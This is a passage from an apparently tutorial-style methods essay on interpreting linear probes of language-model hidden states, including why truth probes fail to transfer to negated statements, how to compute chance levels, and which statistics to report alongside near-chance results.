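Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a feature might be how closely the things named in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. A probe that responds to close association will therefore be right on affirmative statements and wrong on negated ones. Probability follows a similar pattern. In the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and $-0.63$ for negated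 ones. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where this correlation was negative.

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a simple model. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. After centring, a statement's hidden state is roughly

$$h=\tau\,(t_G+p\,t_P)$$

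The vector $t_G$ encodes truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements, while the contribution of $t_P$ changes sign with "not". A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction $2(t_G+t_P)$. Its transfer to negated statements depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors, as with the subjecthood probe's transfer to clefts. When $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, accuracy is below chance. When they have equal length, their contributions cancel and accuracy is 50%, even though both vectors encode truth in the hidden states.

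Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced this balance through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Transfer changed with this balance. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUC close to 0 on the negated versions. By the middle layers, they transferred well to negated statements. Somewhere in between, transfer must pass through chance (50%), and a researcher who probed only that layer would wrongly conclude that nothing transferred.

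The proportion of negated statements in training also matters. Levinstein and Herrmann added the 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so only 3% of the training data was negated. In the model above, a mass-mean probe trained on that mixture would have the direction $t_G+0.93\,t_P$, almost the same as before. Their probes were neural networks, which could in principle treat affirmative and negated statements separately, but with so few negated examples, doing so would have improved the training fit only slightly. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels out of the mass-mean direction. Bürger and colleagues trained logistic regression on such balanced data and reached 94.5% accuracy on topics missing from training.

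Bao and colleagues argue that the original failure lay in the language model rather than the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. By their count, the probes failed on all six topics in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. But they count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, and two of their four probes met that standard on the model with random weights. If each topic were a coin toss, four or more successes out of six would happen 34% of the time, while six failures would happen only 1.6% of the time, as would six successes. The six failures in the smallest model are therefore evidence of a reversed encoding, which can't be distinguished from no encoding by counting successes.

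### When guessing does not score 50%

A researcher has to know what chance is for a test before interpreting a result as below chance. In the earlier example of leave-one-out testing on 24 sentences of each class, a rule that always predicts the more common training label scores 0%, because holding out a sentence leaves 23 training sentences of its class and 24 of the other. A probe with very strong regularisation behaves much like this rule.

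Even a probe that ignores class frequencies can have a chance level below 50%. Take a mass-mean probe that assigns each sentence to the class with the nearer average, and suppose the hidden states are pure noise in 4,000 independent dimensions with variance 1. Holding out one sentence leaves 23 in its own class and 24 in the other, and an average of 23 noise vectors is noisier than an average of 24. The expected squared distance from the held-out sentence to its own class average is therefore $4000(1+1/23)=4174$, compared with $4000(1+1/24)=4167$ to the other class average. This difference is enough to lower average accuracy to about 42%. The dimensions of real hidden states are correlated, so the bias would usually be smaller.

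Holding out one sentence of each class at a time removes the imbalance. For minimal pairs, this also keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split. If the researcher cannot change the design, they can run the whole procedure on shuffled labels and use the average accuracy as the chance level.

Unequal classes in the test set also move the chance level. If a share $\pi$ of the test sentences is grammatical and a probe calls a share $q$ of all sentences grammatical without regard to the truth, its accuracy is

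$$\pi q+(1-\pi)(1-q)$$

On balanced test data, a probe with no information about grammaticality scores 50%, whatever fraction $q$ of sentences it labels grammatical. On unbalanced data, its expected score depends on $q$. Suppose 80% of the training sentences were grammatical, and the probe still labels 80% of sentences grammatical on a new construction where only 20% are. With no information it would score 32%, so an accuracy of 50% would be well above chance. If 80% of the new sentences were grammatical, it would score 68% with no information, and 50% would be well below chance. Averaging the accuracies for the two classes avoids this problem, because an uninformed probe then scores 50% whatever the balance.

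Dividing one accuracy by another makes the chance level less obvious. *How well do truth probes generalise?* measures recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on the dataset itself. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%. A reader objected that a random probe would recover 100%, and the author replied that the comparison is always with the best probe for each dataset. This answers the objection when the best probe is nearly perfect, since a random one then recovers about 50%. But if the best probe scores only 62%, a random probe recovers 81% and passes the 80% threshold. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing, as in the share retained, gives a random probe a score of zero.

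### What a failed transfer counts against

If a probe trained on construction A has an AUC near 0.5 on construction B, and the test set is large and the chance level correctly calculated, then the probe's direction does not separate B's classes. This rules out only one of very many directions, and the probe may have learned that direction from a cue found only in A.

If the shared code $a$ in the earlier model of hidden states has length 1 and the cue peculiar to A has length 8, the mass-mean probe relies mainly on the cue and scores 55% on B. A probe that used only $a$ would score 84%. A more obvious cue in the training construction makes the probe less informative about anything else.

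Failure is more informative when a probe has been trained on many constructions, because the cues specific to each construction partly average out. Suppose each construction's own cue has length 2 and the true out-of-form accuracy is at most 55%. If the probe was trained on one construction, a probe that found the shared code exactly could still reach up to 69% accuracy. With 20 training constructions, that limit falls to 60%. These limits depend on the assumed lengths and on the cues being perpendicular, but they show how a near-chance result could limit the possible strength of a shared linear code.

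Studies of truth probes confirm that better training data can make a failed transfer succeed. When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to the training set, their probes improved on negated statements and also on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were still absent from training. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. In both studies the language model stayed the same, so the earlier failures did not mean that it lacked a shared code.

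The prompt can also affect transfer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on equations with two operations, such as $(37+15)-4=48$, and tested them on simple facts about cities. Transfer was weak when the model received only the bare statement, but the average AUC was 0.96 when the prompt first asked the model to evaluate the statement. They retrained the probes for each prompt, so the question had changed how the model encoded correctness. Linguistic probes are almost always trained and tested on bare sentences, and one that fails to transfer might succeed if the model were asked to judge grammar.

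The target ceiling helps identify the kind of failure. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes trained on similar statements with two names had an AUC of 0.57 on these, while probes trained on the five-name statements reached 0.82. The five-name hidden states therefore encode truth in a form that a linear probe can find. The low transfer score could mean that the two tasks have separate codes, or that the first probe learned a shortcut. With two names, the model can compare two facts without counting.

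If the target ceiling is also near chance, the failure is weak evidence about transfer. The model may not encode the property, or may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read. Agreement could easily be encoded in such a form. Let $n$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, let $v$ be the same for the verb, and suppose the hidden state is $h=n\,u+v\,w$. A sentence is grammatical when $n=v$. If singular and plural subjects are equally common in each class, the average hidden state is zero for both classes, so a mass-mean probe finds no direction, although $n$ and $v$ together determine whether the sentence is grammatical.

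### Small transfer above chance

A small positive result is also ambiguous. Suppose a test set has ten templates, one of which happens to contain the cue the probe learned. The probe classifies every sentence from that template correctly and performs at chance on the other nine, so its accuracy is $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. A weak abstract code that raised accuracy to $0.55$ on every template would give the same overall figure. Accuracies for each template would distinguish the two explanations, provided every template has enough sentences.

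A probe trained on the two-name counting task reached an AUC of 0.57 on the five-name task. On 600 balanced statements, the standard error under pure guessing would be about 0.024, so 0.57 is very unlikely to be luck. But a significance test doesn't identify the signal the probe is using. The statements share a format and a set of cities, and the probe may be relying on either one where it happens to correlate with truth.

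Strong transfer can have the same weakness. Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text were accurate on statements about Spanish words because probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95 there. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a combination of features that agree on the tested statements but would disagree on other text, such as French. One author conceded that nobody could test every possible change, but said the direction had worked on new topics, new statement types and more realistic lies. Each of those results rules out far more alternative explanations than an accuracy slightly above chance, which is compatible with almost any partial overlap between the two constructions.

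### What to publish with a result near chance

A single accuracy of about 50% does not let a reader choose between these explanations. The following figures do most of the work, and most of them come from scores that the researcher already has:

| Figure to publish | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Number of sentences and templates, with an interval that allows for clustering | The study was too small to detect transfer |
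| Result of an equivalence test, with a margin chosen in advance | The true accuracy is close to chance |
| Accuracy at the training threshold and AUC within the new construction | The threshold shifted |
| Accuracy for each class, construction and template | Opposite results cancelled, or one template did all the work |
| Average accuracy with shuffled training labels, using the same splits | Guessing does not score 50% on this test |
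| Accuracy of a probe trained on the new construction | The property is hard to decode there with any training |
| Accuracy after training on several other constructions | The first probe relied on a cue from one construction |

The researcher should also name the layers, prompts and scoring methods tried, and say whether they used test labels or unlabelled test sentences in setting the threshold. For example, a study might report that its probe called all 450 grammatical clefts grammatical but rejected only 14 of 450 ungrammatical ones, an accuracy of 51.6%. It might also report that the AUC within clefts was 0.94 and that a probe trained on clefts reached 0.96. A reader could tell from these figures that the probe's direction had transferred to clefts but its threshold had not.
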